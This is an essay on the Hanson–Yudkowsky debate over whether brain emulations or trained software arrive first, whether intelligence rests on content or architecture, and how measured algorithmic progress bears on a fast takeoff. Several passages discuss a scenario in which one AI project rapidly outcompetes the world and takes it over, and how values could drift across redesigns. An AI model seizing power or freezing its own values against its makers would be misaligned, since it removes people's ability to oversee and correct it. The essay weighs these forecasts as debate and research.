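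Suppose instead that the experts' percentages were right and that progress depends on how many times computing grows a thousandfold. After 2012, the computing used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year for several years, so a thousandfold increase took only three years. At 5–10% per increase, the rest of the distance would take 27 to 57 years, compared with 180 to 380 on Hanson's method. Nobody could sustain tenfold growth for that long, but the example shows that Hanson's method gives centuries mostly because it measures progress in years.

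Hanson did not put his question to brain mappers. In 2012 the standard complete wiring map of a nervous system was still the roundworm's, with 302 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, so on a linear scale brain mapping had covered less than a hundred-millionth of the distance. Emulation looked as close as a century away only because forecasters expected the cost of scanning and computing to keep falling exponentially. When Hanson predicted that emulation would come first, he was therefore comparing an exponential forecast for emulation with a linear one for AI.

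### Bostrom's opposite ordering

Bostrom had co-written the Roadmap, and in *Superintelligence* he still thought that the scanning, image interpretation and hardware needed for emulation could be ready by very roughly the middle of the century. But he considered it fairly likely that other AI would reach human-level intelligence first. He gave a reason in an essay for The Conversation that year, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. He expected cruder methods to produce a distorted, "human-ish" mind before anyone could make a faithful emulation. Even before that, he thought, brain research would probably lead to "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying its biological details.

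This objection has force even if Hanson is right that AI researchers make slow progress by themselves. A partial understanding of the brain may be very useful to a programmer, even though a partial em is of little use as a worker. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* builds on this point, arguing that researchers would pass through many partial emulations on the way to a whole one and that AI developers would take over any that proved powerful. However, Bostrom also wrote in the essay that nobody knew which path would succeed first.

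Specialists disagreed sharply about emulation. Bostrom and Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence chose whole-brain emulation, but none of the hundred most cited authors in AI did.

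Hanson bet on his view at even odds with Joshua Fox. The bet will be settled when machine intelligence at or above human level controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do, counting their brains as computers. If emulation-based machines control more of that power than other machines do, Fox pays Hanson whatever $3,000 in a stock-market index fund has grown to. Otherwise Hanson pays Fox. Hanson's stated reason was the huge cost of building a substitute for everything the human mind has accumulated, when emulation could copy it all.

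### Software came first

Trained software has far outpaced brain emulation. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the length of the coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, was doubling every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. Meanwhile, nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's.

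80,000 Hours expects software that can do most jobs a person can do at a computer by the early 2030s, while the Allen Institute expects human brain emulation to take a few more decades. Progress in AI is uneven, but the assumption that other AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived has already failed in several of the subfields that Hanson asked about. In 2012, for example, Mitchell estimated that analogical reasoning was 5% of the way to human level. About ten years later, a critic of Hanson's method gave an OpenAI language model ten letter-string puzzles of the kind Mitchell had studied, and it solved nine.

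Bostrom was right about the order, but the spillover he described played little part in it. Today's models are networks of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections, an idea AI researchers took from neuroscience decades before anyone seriously tried to emulate a brain. The main change after 2012 was how much computing, data and money they put into it.

Hanson made a similar bet with Matthew Barnett on whether ems will come before de novo AGI. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether Hanson would win, and in autumn 2024 the 71 forecasters gave him a 3% chance. They gave Hanson a 1% chance of winning another bet, that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025.

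The bet with Fox may stay open for years because of its terms. Even at 10^15 operations a second per brain, the lowest of the Roadmap's estimates above, eight billion people have as much computing power as 800 million chips that each perform 10^16 operations a second. But if the bet were settled with today's kind of AI, Fox would win. The two men agreed to judge the machines by whether they were closer to an emulation of one person's cell connections or to the general algorithms in AI journals, and language models are plainly closer to the algorithms.

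### What Hanson kept and what he gave up

When Hanson restated his position on the risks of AI in early 2023, he still expected a transition to an economy dominated by AI, perhaps as brain emulations (ems) "but perhaps also in more alien forms", as quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He also wrote that ems could do well in such a world "if they exist". He now left open whether ems would arrive before other human-level AI, although their early arrival had been the premise of his 2016 book.

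He revised his expected timing much less. He placed the transition "sometime in the next few centuries", and now argued from the history of economic growth, in which the economy has doubled much faster in each new era than in the one before. He also recalled that impressive demonstrations had set off mistaken fears of full automation about every three decades since the 1930s. The rebuttal questioned how anyone could know when such a trend applies. Nobody would use the pace of past economic transitions to predict what a very large nuclear bomb would do to New York, because one first has to understand what the bomb does. The survey had the same problem, because respondents could describe the past 20 years accurately and still not know whether the next 20 would work the same way.

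Some people still see a use for emulation. Carboncopies presents it as a hedge in case scaling up present methods stops being cost-effective, since further progress may then depend on insights from the human brain. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* agrees with much of that essay but thinks mapping whole brains would make AI safer. Faster AI research might also make emulation possible sooner, though perhaps not by much, because *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data, which must come from laboratory work.

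The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines whether ems could arrive in time to reduce the risks of the first superintelligent systems. If the dates given by the Allen Institute and 80,000 Hours are right, ems would probably arrive at least a decade too late. The memo separately discusses what ems might do in the longer term, such as serving as a reference for what humans value. They could do this even if other advanced AI came first, as long as the copies are accurate and people still have some say over the future when the ems are ready.

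## Accumulated content against architecture

Trained software arrived before brain emulation, but that did not settle how human the first advanced AI would be. Hanson had also predicted that later minds would be made from the content of existing ones, because rediscovering everything that earlier minds had worked out would take too long. This reason applies to de novo AI as well as to ems.

The argument grew out of the dispute about foom. In *Wrapping Up*, a December 2008 post, Hanson defined a system's content as its small modular features and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. A feature is modular if one can add or replace it without redesigning everything else. In a city, the street plan is architecture, while a shop or a bus route is content.

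Hanson then imagined a large community of AI developers with paying customers. The developers mostly follow common standards and share content. Their products improve as they add content, at a rate that depends on how much they already have, and architecture makes only a minor difference. The industry as a whole might grow very quickly, but any one project would find it very hard to get far ahead of the others.

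Yudkowsky thought that intelligence was mostly architecture, and that architecture was mostly deep insights. Part of his disagreement with Hanson was about words. Yudkowsky counted a habit such as looking for causes as architecture, while Hanson used "content" for anything inside the architecture that helps a mind direct its attention well. Hanson later conceded that if a better brain owed its power to a million little pieces, he would say "content" where Yudkowsky might say "architecture". The remaining question is whether a mind becomes powerful mostly through a few large changes or through a great many small ones.

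### Raw data and the human baby

Yudkowsky expected AIs to have trouble sharing what they learned. In 2008 nearly every project had its own design. He argued that if two AIs each formed a concept of an apple independently, they would in effect think about apples in different languages. Programmers would find it easier to let a new system learn from examples again than to import another system's conclusions, so an AI's improvements would mostly not spread to other AIs.

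Hanson answered in *Shared AI Wins* that this variety was a sign of a young field. New technologies usually start out in many styles, including ones like steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, then converge on a few. Commercial developers also have more reason than academics to match standards. He called it "pure fantasy" to think anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematically inspired architecture. He said nobody could build a cell, an ecosystem or a developed economy that way, because each needs a lot of good content as well as good structure.

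Those examples support a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. Cells, ecosystems and economies all grew from simpler beginnings without anyone supplying the content from outside. They took a very long time, so the comparison suggests that starting from raw data is slow and resource-intensive, but not impossible.

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data fed into the right architecture, while admitting that the analogy was generally terrible. Hanson replied that a baby does get raw data and has a good architecture, but that its genes also supply a lot of information about which patterns to expect and attend to. He added that parents direct its attention to useful things and tell it a great deal.

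Yudkowsky replied that this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that the AI would start with far less built-in information, most of it priors, or initial expectations about the world. But he said the programmers could not leave out Bayes' rule, by which he meant shifting belief towards whatever makes the evidence more likely. Hanson agreed that they should include it if they could do so cleanly, but doubted that it would help them much. He said they would still have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

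Both men gave the AI a starting design, some built-in expectations and data to learn from. They disagreed about how much a good learner could work out for itself.

### Eurisko and Cyc

Hanson's preferred example was the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who had tried both approaches. Lenat's program Eurisko, from the early 1980s, used rules of thumb to search for ideas and could revise those rules. It became famous for winning tournaments with unconventional tactics. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built.

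But programs of this kind made promising discoveries at first and then stalled as they exhausted the rules they had started with. Lenat concluded that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. In 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself.

Cyc stores a fact as a relation between symbols. To record Bob's job, for example, someone links the symbol for Bob to the symbol for engineer with the relation "works as". An inference engine then combines these facts into chains of valid reasoning. The company behind Cyc says the database holds 25 million axioms, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 blog post that scores both men's predictions. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993 that adjusting an empty architecture can achieve only so much, and that someone eventually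 has to "bite the Content bullet".

In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson found this view reasonable and praised the size and integration of the database. Hanson expected that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats. But he added that Cyc had captured only a small fraction of common sense and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

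Yudkowsky considered nearly all of Cyc's knowledge fake. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as before. Cyc might still count and check some simple axioms, but in his view nothing connected its symbol for Paris to the city. Hanson objected that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation. Yudkowsky answered that people can train a chimpanzee, whose brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

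One reader of the exchange pointed out that a book of Go problems can turn a motivated person into a strong amateur, but nobody had yet written a program that played at that level, even though programmers had the same books. The difficult part was therefore the processing that turns information into knowledge. Another reader compared a large database to a coded message. A single statement that one unnamed thing is on another could be about a cat and a mat or a dog and a sofa. But few interpretations fit a large set of statements that use the same symbols, although finding the right one might take enormous computing power.

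Hanson was not persuaded that Cyc was a dead end. He expected AIs that could use Cyc to be feasible well before AIs that could use random human writing, because Cyc's contents were more structured.

### Twenty doublings

Hanson also quantified how much architecture would have to contribute to a foom. He supposed that there were twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness, making it just capable enough to find the next. Together they would multiply its power by 2^20, or about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough.

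A factor of a million would not be enough for an AI to overpower the world by Hanson's measure of power, which was something like economic output. He reckoned that the world had about 10^10 people, so the AI would have to be about 10^10 times as capable as one person. That is 33 doublings from human level. The AI would start out weaker than a person, and if it began at a thousandth of human ability, it would need 43 doublings.

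Yudkowsky had a smaller improvement in mind. He guessed that an AI might take years to reach a critical point, after which an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude would give it advanced nanotechnology, and further growth would follow. Two to six orders of magnitude are 7 to 20 doublings, so Hanson's twenty insights, if each doubled the AI's power, would reach the top of that range. The size of each insight matters as much as the number of insights. Ten insights that each multiplied a system's power by ten would give 10^10, the full increase Hanson required.

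Foom is therefore still possible under this arithmetic, but it requires a dense series of large insights that one project finds before anyone else does. Hanson asked what evidence there was for such a series, and whether natural selection had ever produced one.

### The 2011 rematch

In 2011, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at Jane Street whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists had of theirs. Before the debate, 45 audience members sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of the event, Hanson counted this as a win but remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

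Yudkowsky argued that the brain's design could not be very complicated. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, and its 30,000 or so genes have to specify the entire body. Comparing what cognitive scientists understood with what they did not, he guessed that researchers needed "about ten more insights" to build a working mind, each about as large as Judea Pearl's account of causality. He admitted that this was an intuition. Later in the debate he suggested that one or two insights might be enough for an AI to outcompete everyone else.

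Hanson compared the mind to New York. He predicted that few people would move to a new city in the desert, even one designed with better roads, pipes and subways, because a city's value comes from the great number of people in it and the many specific things they do.

But a city's content is harder to move than an AI's. Millions of New Yorkers would each have to give up a job and a home, whereas a programmer can copy a library of text into a new system overnight. A new design that can use the old one's content starts with that content as well as its own advantages. Hanson's comparison works best for content tied to one design, which is how Yudkowsky had described all AI content.

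Much of the debate was about what explains differences in intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Yudkowsky saw this common IQ factor as a sign of powerful general features in the design of minds. Hanson offered other explanations. Clever people may have children with people who are clever in other ways, skill at one task may help with another, or brains may differ in some chemical resource that every task uses.

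In 2014 he added that the same pattern would appear if the mind had independent modules, each doing one kind of job, and most tasks needed many of them. Suppose there are 100 equally important modules whose quality varies independently from person to person, and a score on any task is the sum of the qualities of 50 of them. Two tasks picked at random share 25 modules on average, so people's scores on them correlate at about 0.5. This produces a strong common factor even though nobody has a design feature that others lack, so the IQ factor is weak evidence for either side.

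Yudkowsky's better example was chimpanzees. Their brains have almost the same areas as ours, and the five million years since the two lines split left little time for evolution to build complex new machinery. Yet a modest change in the brain produced a species that does science, while chimpanzees play no part in the economy. He mentioned Kanzi, an ape who picked up signs as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother. Kanzi's abilities astonished people, but he did not learn to do science. Yudkowsky added that chimpanzees do not outperform humans in any branch of science, despite having similar brains and, in some branches, more relevant experience.

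Hanson replied that the human advantage was culture. Language let people pass on discoveries precisely, and free hands and wide travels gave them more use for what they learned. Culture may bring only small benefits until a species can support enough of it, so a slight difference in brains could have had a huge effect once humans crossed that threshold. He thought chimpanzees were clever enough for many simple jobs in the economy but, like most animals that people have failed to domesticate, would not take orders.

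Hanson conceded that a small change in the brain had let one species overtake all others. But in his explanation, the change worked by allowing humans to accumulate content, and it happened once. He asked how many more changes like it there could be, and neither man had any way to count them.

Hanson supported his side with the history of innovation, as he also did when defending his survey. Economists who study innovation find that even the rare inventions with wide uses usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers every mental task, so a single invention that improved all of it would be extraordinarily broad. He also observed that the first humans and the first farmers could not immediately support much larger populations. Instead, their populations began to grow faster, which he attributed to better ways of spreading innovations.

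Hanson's other reasons came from AI research. Veteran researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Most successes came from cheaper hardware or from combining many small contributions, as IBM did to build Watson, its quiz-playing computer. He still cited Lenat's change of mind, but now conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or content in the wrong format.

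### Thousands of modules and one way of training them

Hanson restated his case in 2014 in response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He described intelligence as the average of a mind's ability at many tasks. He argued that evolution had filled the human brain with well-honed modules, and that a machine that performed well over a comparable range of tasks would probably need thousands of good ones. One project would have to improve most of these modules to out-innovate the rest of the world, with far less help than its rivals gave one another. He said that as an AI researcher he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

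Hanson illustrated this with a person in the year 1000 who has heard that something called industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself. Industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expected superintelligence to develop the same way.

The argument depends on each module needing its own inventor. That was largely true of the software Hanson had worked on, but in a neural network a single training procedure adjusts the whole network, and specialised parts form as they become useful. Someone who improves the procedure can improve thousands of those parts together, so a mind may well need thousands of modules without needing a separate invention for each. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* makes the related point that a real improvement to the transformer, the network design behind today's language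 models, would help with speech, text and images.

Yudkowsky later claimed that he had been closer to the truth here, because OpenAI's GPT-3 had a simpler design and a wider range of abilities than even he had argued for. According to the blog post, he had said in the debate that human-level AI would be able to learn many different jobs, but he had not clearly said that its design would be simple.

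### Measuring what improved

Researchers can now measure some of this using language models. They often express an improvement in training as a multiplier. A new method that matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the computing has a multiplier of 10.

Machine-learning researchers call any change to a network's structure a change in "architecture", but Hanson uses the word more narrowly. Replacing one type of network with another is an architectural change in his sense too. Changing the formula that a network's units use to turn input into output is closer to the small modular improvements he expected to matter most.

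Computing grew more than training efficiency did. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that raw computing grew by seven orders of magnitude in about a decade, while better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient. Measured in orders of magnitude, computing contributed about 62% of the total. Epoch AI's earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed 60–95% of the gains to more computing and training data and 5–40% to new algorithms.

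This is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's 2008 guess that a mind about as clever as a human could run on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that anyone who had believed him would have been extremely surprised by the next decade of AI. A commenter disagreed, arguing that researchers in 2008 would have made a lot of progress if someone had sent them the key later papers without the later chips.

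Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the factor of 22,000 came from. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and compared how much computing each needed. Most of the improvements cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the combined gain was only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate figures. If Hanson's twenty doublings overlapped in the same way, they would combine to a factor of less than a million.

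The switch from LSTMs to transformers mattered much more. An LSTM reads a text in order and keeps a running memory, while a transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. The researchers extrapolate that it would be 352-fold at the scale of 2023 training runs.

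For example, suppose the avoidable part of a model's error shrinks in proportion to C^-0.08 for the old design and C^-0.10 for the new one, where C is the computing used. To match the new design at C, the old one needs computing proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25. The multiplier therefore grows as C^0.25, so using a thousand times as much computing makes it 5.6 times as large. These exponents are illustrative, but small differences in the real ones have similarly large effects.

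Gundlach and colleagues attribute a further factor of 3.7 to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The other changes they counted contribute another factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,360, and the two largest changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gap to 22,000 may come from better data, other innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

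In Hanson's units, a factor of 3,360 is nearly 12 doublings, and the move to transformers accounts for more than eight of them. At least one insight has therefore been far more powerful than any he imagined in his example, and it counts as architecture by his own definition. But the gain depended on an enormous computing budget. With a budget of only about 10^16 operations, all the progress in algorithms together may have been worth only about a factor of 20. A team in a basement could have invented the transformer and seen only a modest improvement. Yudkowsky was right that such insights existed, but this one mostly benefited people who could pay for very large training runs.

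Better data also had a large effect. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that core architectures and training methods hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, while models grew and their training data became larger and better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. They trained small models on different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over the whole period, better data produced a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent.

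| What improved | Period | Multiplier | Doublings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of computing | About 2012–2023 | 10^7 | 23 | Estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues |
| LSTM to transformer | 2012–2023 | 352 | 8.5 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Balance of model size and data | 2012–2023 | 3.7 | 1.9 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Other measured changes | 2012–2023 | 2.6 | 1.4 | Gundlach and colleagues |
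| Quality of text | 2019–2025 | 12.0 | 3.6 | Patel and Han |
| Model recipe | 2019–2025 | 3.7 | 1.9 | Patel and Han |

The two studies seem to disagree about whether design or data mattered more because they start at different points. Patel and Han start with the recipe for GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest architectural change, the switch to transformers. Together, the results suggest one big design change followed by years in which data improved more than design.

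Neither study is conclusive. Patel and Han used tiny training runs and easy multiple-choice tests, and they think careful selection of text may matter less for large models. They also warn that many design changes were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment cannot show. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude of compute.

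Some evidence also favors architecture. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach looked at speedruns, in which people compete to train a model to a set standard as fast as possible. Architectural improvements seem to have contributed most of the progress. However, he counts changes such as new activation functions and skip connections as architecture, and excludes shifts as broad as the one to transformers. Many of these smaller changes would fit Hanson's picture of accumulating small improvements.

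Even the overall pace is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates that the computing needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. But Epoch AI reports that published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including their margins of error. Its own best guess is tenfold. At that rate, training would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. That is the same factor as Hanson's twenty insights, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI thinks better data and the growing benefits of a few old changes explain much of the gain.

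### Whether one project can race ahead

Hanson's claim about content matters first for whether one project can leave the others behind. So far the field has developed much as he expected. Most developers settled on neural networks, and then on the transformer, so an improvement one group publishes is usually useful to the rest. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also sides with him on sharing content. Developers routinely reuse one trained network as a component of another, and they can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their connection strengths.

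Several commenters would have given this point to Yudkowsky. Averaging generally works only for networks that share their early training, and two separately trained language models cannot directly exchange what they have learned. Developers still train most large models from scratch. When content does move between models, it is often as text that one model generates and another trains on. Learning from another model can save a great deal of work. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one and kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for about 3% of its training cost.

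A leading company can also keep its best data and methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) acknowledges this as a weakness of its economic model, which assumes that improvements reach every developer, but argues that its long-run conclusions hold as long as some progress is shared. In a foom, however, a lead of a few weeks could matter long before those conclusions apply. The measurements also show how AI improved while people did most of the research, whereas Yudkowsky's prediction was about what would happen once AIs did it themselves.

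### Cyc lost, and human text won

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Leading language models don't need its database and can do far more than Cyc. Hanson was also wrong about the order of events, since AIs learned to use ordinary writing without first learning to use hand-coded facts.

A language model starts as a network with random connection strengths and learns by predicting the next piece of a text. It receives words as arbitrary numbers, so it begins much as Cyc would after Yudkowsky had replaced all its English names. It then learns from the text alone how the numbers relate to one another. The reader who compared a database to a coded message had described this principle and the enormous computing power it would require.

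Training a language model on human writing looks very like the "pure fantasy" of feeding raw data into a general architecture. But writing is less raw than hours of film from a street camera, because the people who wrote it had already decided what was worth noticing, named it and explained how it worked. Language models acquire from it a large part of the heritage that Hanson said AI would need, so he was right about where the content would come from, though mistaken in thinking that people would have to organise it for the machine first.

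Yudkowsky had also expected AI to use human writing. In the 2011 debate he described a program that would absorb great quantities of information from the Internet once a few key insights had made it intelligent enough to understand what it read. Language models instead acquired most of their general ability by reading. He had expected a well-designed mind to need much less data than a person does, but language models need vastly more text than anyone could read.

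### When content makes a mind human

The success of training on human text does not yet show that content makes an AI human-like, because some content comes from elsewhere. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and became stronger than earlier versions that had studied them. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that centuries of accumulated human skill were worth little. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Go is also unusually easy to practise, since a computer can play millions of games by exact rules and can always determine who won. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft, a game with hidden information and much messier situations, had to start from records of human play.

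Human content can also give a machine skill without making it think like a person. Tax software contains thousands of rules that people wrote, and it may reach the same figures as an accountant, but nobody would call it a similar mind. Hanson's argument puts AI near the human region only if the content affects how the system thinks and behaves more generally. Cyc's facts would probably not have done this even if the project had succeeded, because its inference engine would have reasoned the same way about any facts.

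Ordinary writing is a stronger candidate. It records what people find interesting, how they excuse themselves and what they expect of one another, and a system that predicts it well has to learn these patterns along with the facts. Because a language model is formed from human writing, there is some reason to expect it to behave like a human. This is much weaker evidence that its internal workings are similar to ours, and it is harder to say whether it also acquires human values.

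The human share of the content may also shrink. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web crawl, and selecting from it more carefully can bring only limited gains. AI companies now add text written by other models. Many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for what works. Some of what a model learns this way is its own discovery, as AlphaGo Zero's tactics were, although AlphaGo Zero began with random play and a language model begins with habits learned from human writing.

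## How inherited content was supposed to carry human values

Hanson expected later minds to inherit human values along with human skills and facts, without anyone having to define those values first. He explained why in *Two Visions of Heritage*, posted on 9 December 2008, late in his debate with Yudkowsky. By heritage he meant all the innovations in the design of cells, bodies and minds, and in the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. He wrote that most of this heritage is content that competition produced bit by bit, and that it implicitly contains beliefs and values.

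A hospital's triage rules are an example. Nurses who follow them treat a collapsed lung before a broken wrist, whichever patient arrived first or has more money. The rules rest on beliefs about which injuries kill quickly, and on the judgement that a rich patient's life is worth no more than a poor one's. A new hospital that copies the rules inherits both the beliefs and the judgement, even if its founders never discuss ethics.

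A mind can learn about a value without adopting it. A detective may understand what burglars want and use that knowledge to catch them. Inherited content therefore passes on values only if the new mind acts on it as the old one did. A faithful emulation would, because its brain works like the original's. A mind with a different architecture might know human values only as facts about humans.

### What ems would keep

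Hanson thought of heritage as layers of different ages. The older layers improve more slowly, so people switch to newer ones when they can, as they did when farming replaced hunting. Becoming ems would be another such switch, leaving them far less dependent on the heritage of biology, hunting and farming, but still heavily dependent on that of minds and industry. Later, someone could make other AIs by moving the content of minds into new architectures. He expected beliefs and values to keep changing throughout.

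This order suggests which values would be at risk first. An em copied from a mother's brain would start with her love for her children and her fear of heights. But ems don't give birth, and they can restore a backup after an accident, so those feelings would have little use in their way of life, while keeping a promise to a customer would be as useful as before.

Hanson also described a more direct way for the past to last. Ems need not age, so some of today's people could survive as "ancients" on the margins of far-future societies. He doubted that future people would enforce property claims that gave most income to a few ancients. But he thought they would probably enforce limited claims, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves, and the ancients could live well enough on a tiny share of such a rich economy. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would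 come to reject the larger claims, and Hanson said he might write a post about it. The answer matters for the ancients because the same majority would decide whether to honour their smaller claims.

### The portrait that Yudkowsky rejected

The other vision in the post's title was Hanson's portrait of Yudkowsky's view, written in the style of scripture. In it, a team of geniuses, probably alive today, designs a mind that suddenly takes over the world. The AI reinvents everything from its architecture and raw data, so it can erase all earlier heritage except what its makers told it to love. It rules as a loving god if its makers were wise, but the universe becomes a horror if they were not.

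Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent his views "even poorly", and two days later he listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why*. His AI would learn from a small group of programmer-teachers and then from a huge pool of electronic data, so it would not start from nothing. Its makers would have it work out what the whole human species would want on reflection and adopt whatever had the most coherent support, rather than give it their personal values or a list of good things such as happiness or socialism. He guessed that a good superintelligence would set up a world with better rules and then fade into the background, but thought he had no right to program that guess into it.

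Hanson answered that the desire to satisfy everyone's considered wishes is still one person's desire, and that many people would consider an attempt to impose it an act of war. Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into equal shares. He argued that such a person acts on a personal value, fairness, but is not on the same moral level as someone who takes the whole pie.

After Yudkowsky corrected the description of his view, he and Hanson disagreed less about whether human values should reach the future than about how they could. Yudkowsky expected an AI built without deep insight to change its values haphazardly as it improved itself, until it was smart enough to freeze them permanently. He wanted a guarantee that the right values would survive a billion successive changes to the AI's design. Hanson offered no guarantee and relied on each generation of minds being made largely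 from the content of the previous one.

### Matching values between similar minds

In *Wrapping Up*, published two days before the heritage post, Hanson gave two reasons to worry less about foom in a world with ems. Other AIs would have less of a hardware advantage over ems than over people, and modelling AI architectures on em architectures "would allow more reliable value matches". He did not explain the second reason.

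A human value such as loyalty to a friend depends on how a brain recognises people, remembers favours and anticipates shame. If a new AI has parts that do the same jobs, its designers can transfer the value along with most of what it depends on. Otherwise they have to translate it, and a small error may matter in a situation nobody tested. Yudkowsky had argued that AIs with different designs would think about apples in different languages, and loyalty is presumably harder to translate.

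A familiar design also makes it easier to judge a mind in advance. According to Hanson, Yudkowsky feared that an AI's values while it was weak would reveal little about its values once it was strong. People have thousands of years of experience with humans who gained power. Much of that experience is discouraging, but it shows what to look out for.

In a toy calculation, a better match greatly slows the loss of human values but doesn't stop it. Suppose a mind's values are a long list of separate items, and a share r of the remaining human items survives each time designers rebuild minds. After n rebuildings, r^n of the original items remain. If 98% survive each time, about half remain after 34 rebuildings and 36% after 50. If only 90% survive, about half remain after seven and 0.5% after 50. The calculation assumes that a lost value never returns, but minds might rediscover the useful ones.

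Hanson's claim is weakest when designers model a new AI on an em instead of copying one. They then have to choose which features to keep, which requires some of the understanding that copying let them avoid. They might keep the features that made the em productive but not those that made it kind. The neuromorphic AI that Bostrom expected could fail in the same way, even though its workings partly resembled ours. Trained software also arrived before ems, so AI developers had no em architecture to match.

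### The advantage of arriving first

Hanson later gave a separate reason to prefer that ems come first. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, he imagines an older Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016 as much as possible. This engineer should hope that Microsoft's operating systems stay dominant, because programmers who move to a new framework redesign much of their software and discard old choices. A young engineer with the same goal should hope they are replaced, since newcomers can shape a new framework from the start. People who only want good software should want frameworks to change neither too fast nor too slowly.

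He then treats human minds and ordinary software as two competing frameworks for intelligence. If software replaces nearly all human workers before ems exist, its engineers will have copied only the features of the brain they understood. By the time they understand more, they may have invested so much in other designs that borrowing from brains is no longer worthwhile.

If ems come first, they take over almost all jobs at once. They cost less than human workers, so businesses use them for many tasks they would otherwise have given to software. Systems for communication, trade, war and politics then stay fitted to human-like minds for longer, with Hanson again measuring time in doublings of the world economy. Ems would also take brain emulations apart to improve them, and would learn more from this than people could without ems. Some of what they found would end up in ordinary software, which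 would therefore inherit more from human minds.

A reader asked what lasting influence horses have had on transport. One reply was that horses need much the same things as people, so nobody had to change much to accommodate them. The example suggests that early arrivals have little lasting influence unless others have to build around their peculiarities. Ems would have a better chance of lasting influence than horses, because they would design the later systems as well as work in them.

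But software that inherits its design from ems may not inherit their values. Far-future software might still divide its work into projects with managers and deadlines because ems once did, yet care about nothing that the ems cared about. Hanson limited his conclusion accordingly. He recommended the em scenario to people who want things like typical humans to persist for longer, and he noted that many young software engineers seemed to prefer the other scenario.

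### Yudkowsky's question

Yudkowsky was struck that Hanson could predict endless change in values without seeming upset. He asked Hanson for an example, and whether he would regard any such change as a disaster. He argued that if very few future agents want what you want, you should expect the future to contain very little that you value. So he asked what good things Hanson expected to exist even if almost nobody valued them. If there were none, Yudkowsky argued, Hanson was describing "a universe empty of value", and people should take almost any risk to prevent it.

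Hanson answered with his example of ems who are only mildly upset at dying. An em copied in the morning and ended that night loses a day of experience, while the person it came from carries on in the other copies. Hanson could see why ems would come to feel this way, and it didn't seem terrible to him. He added that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be.

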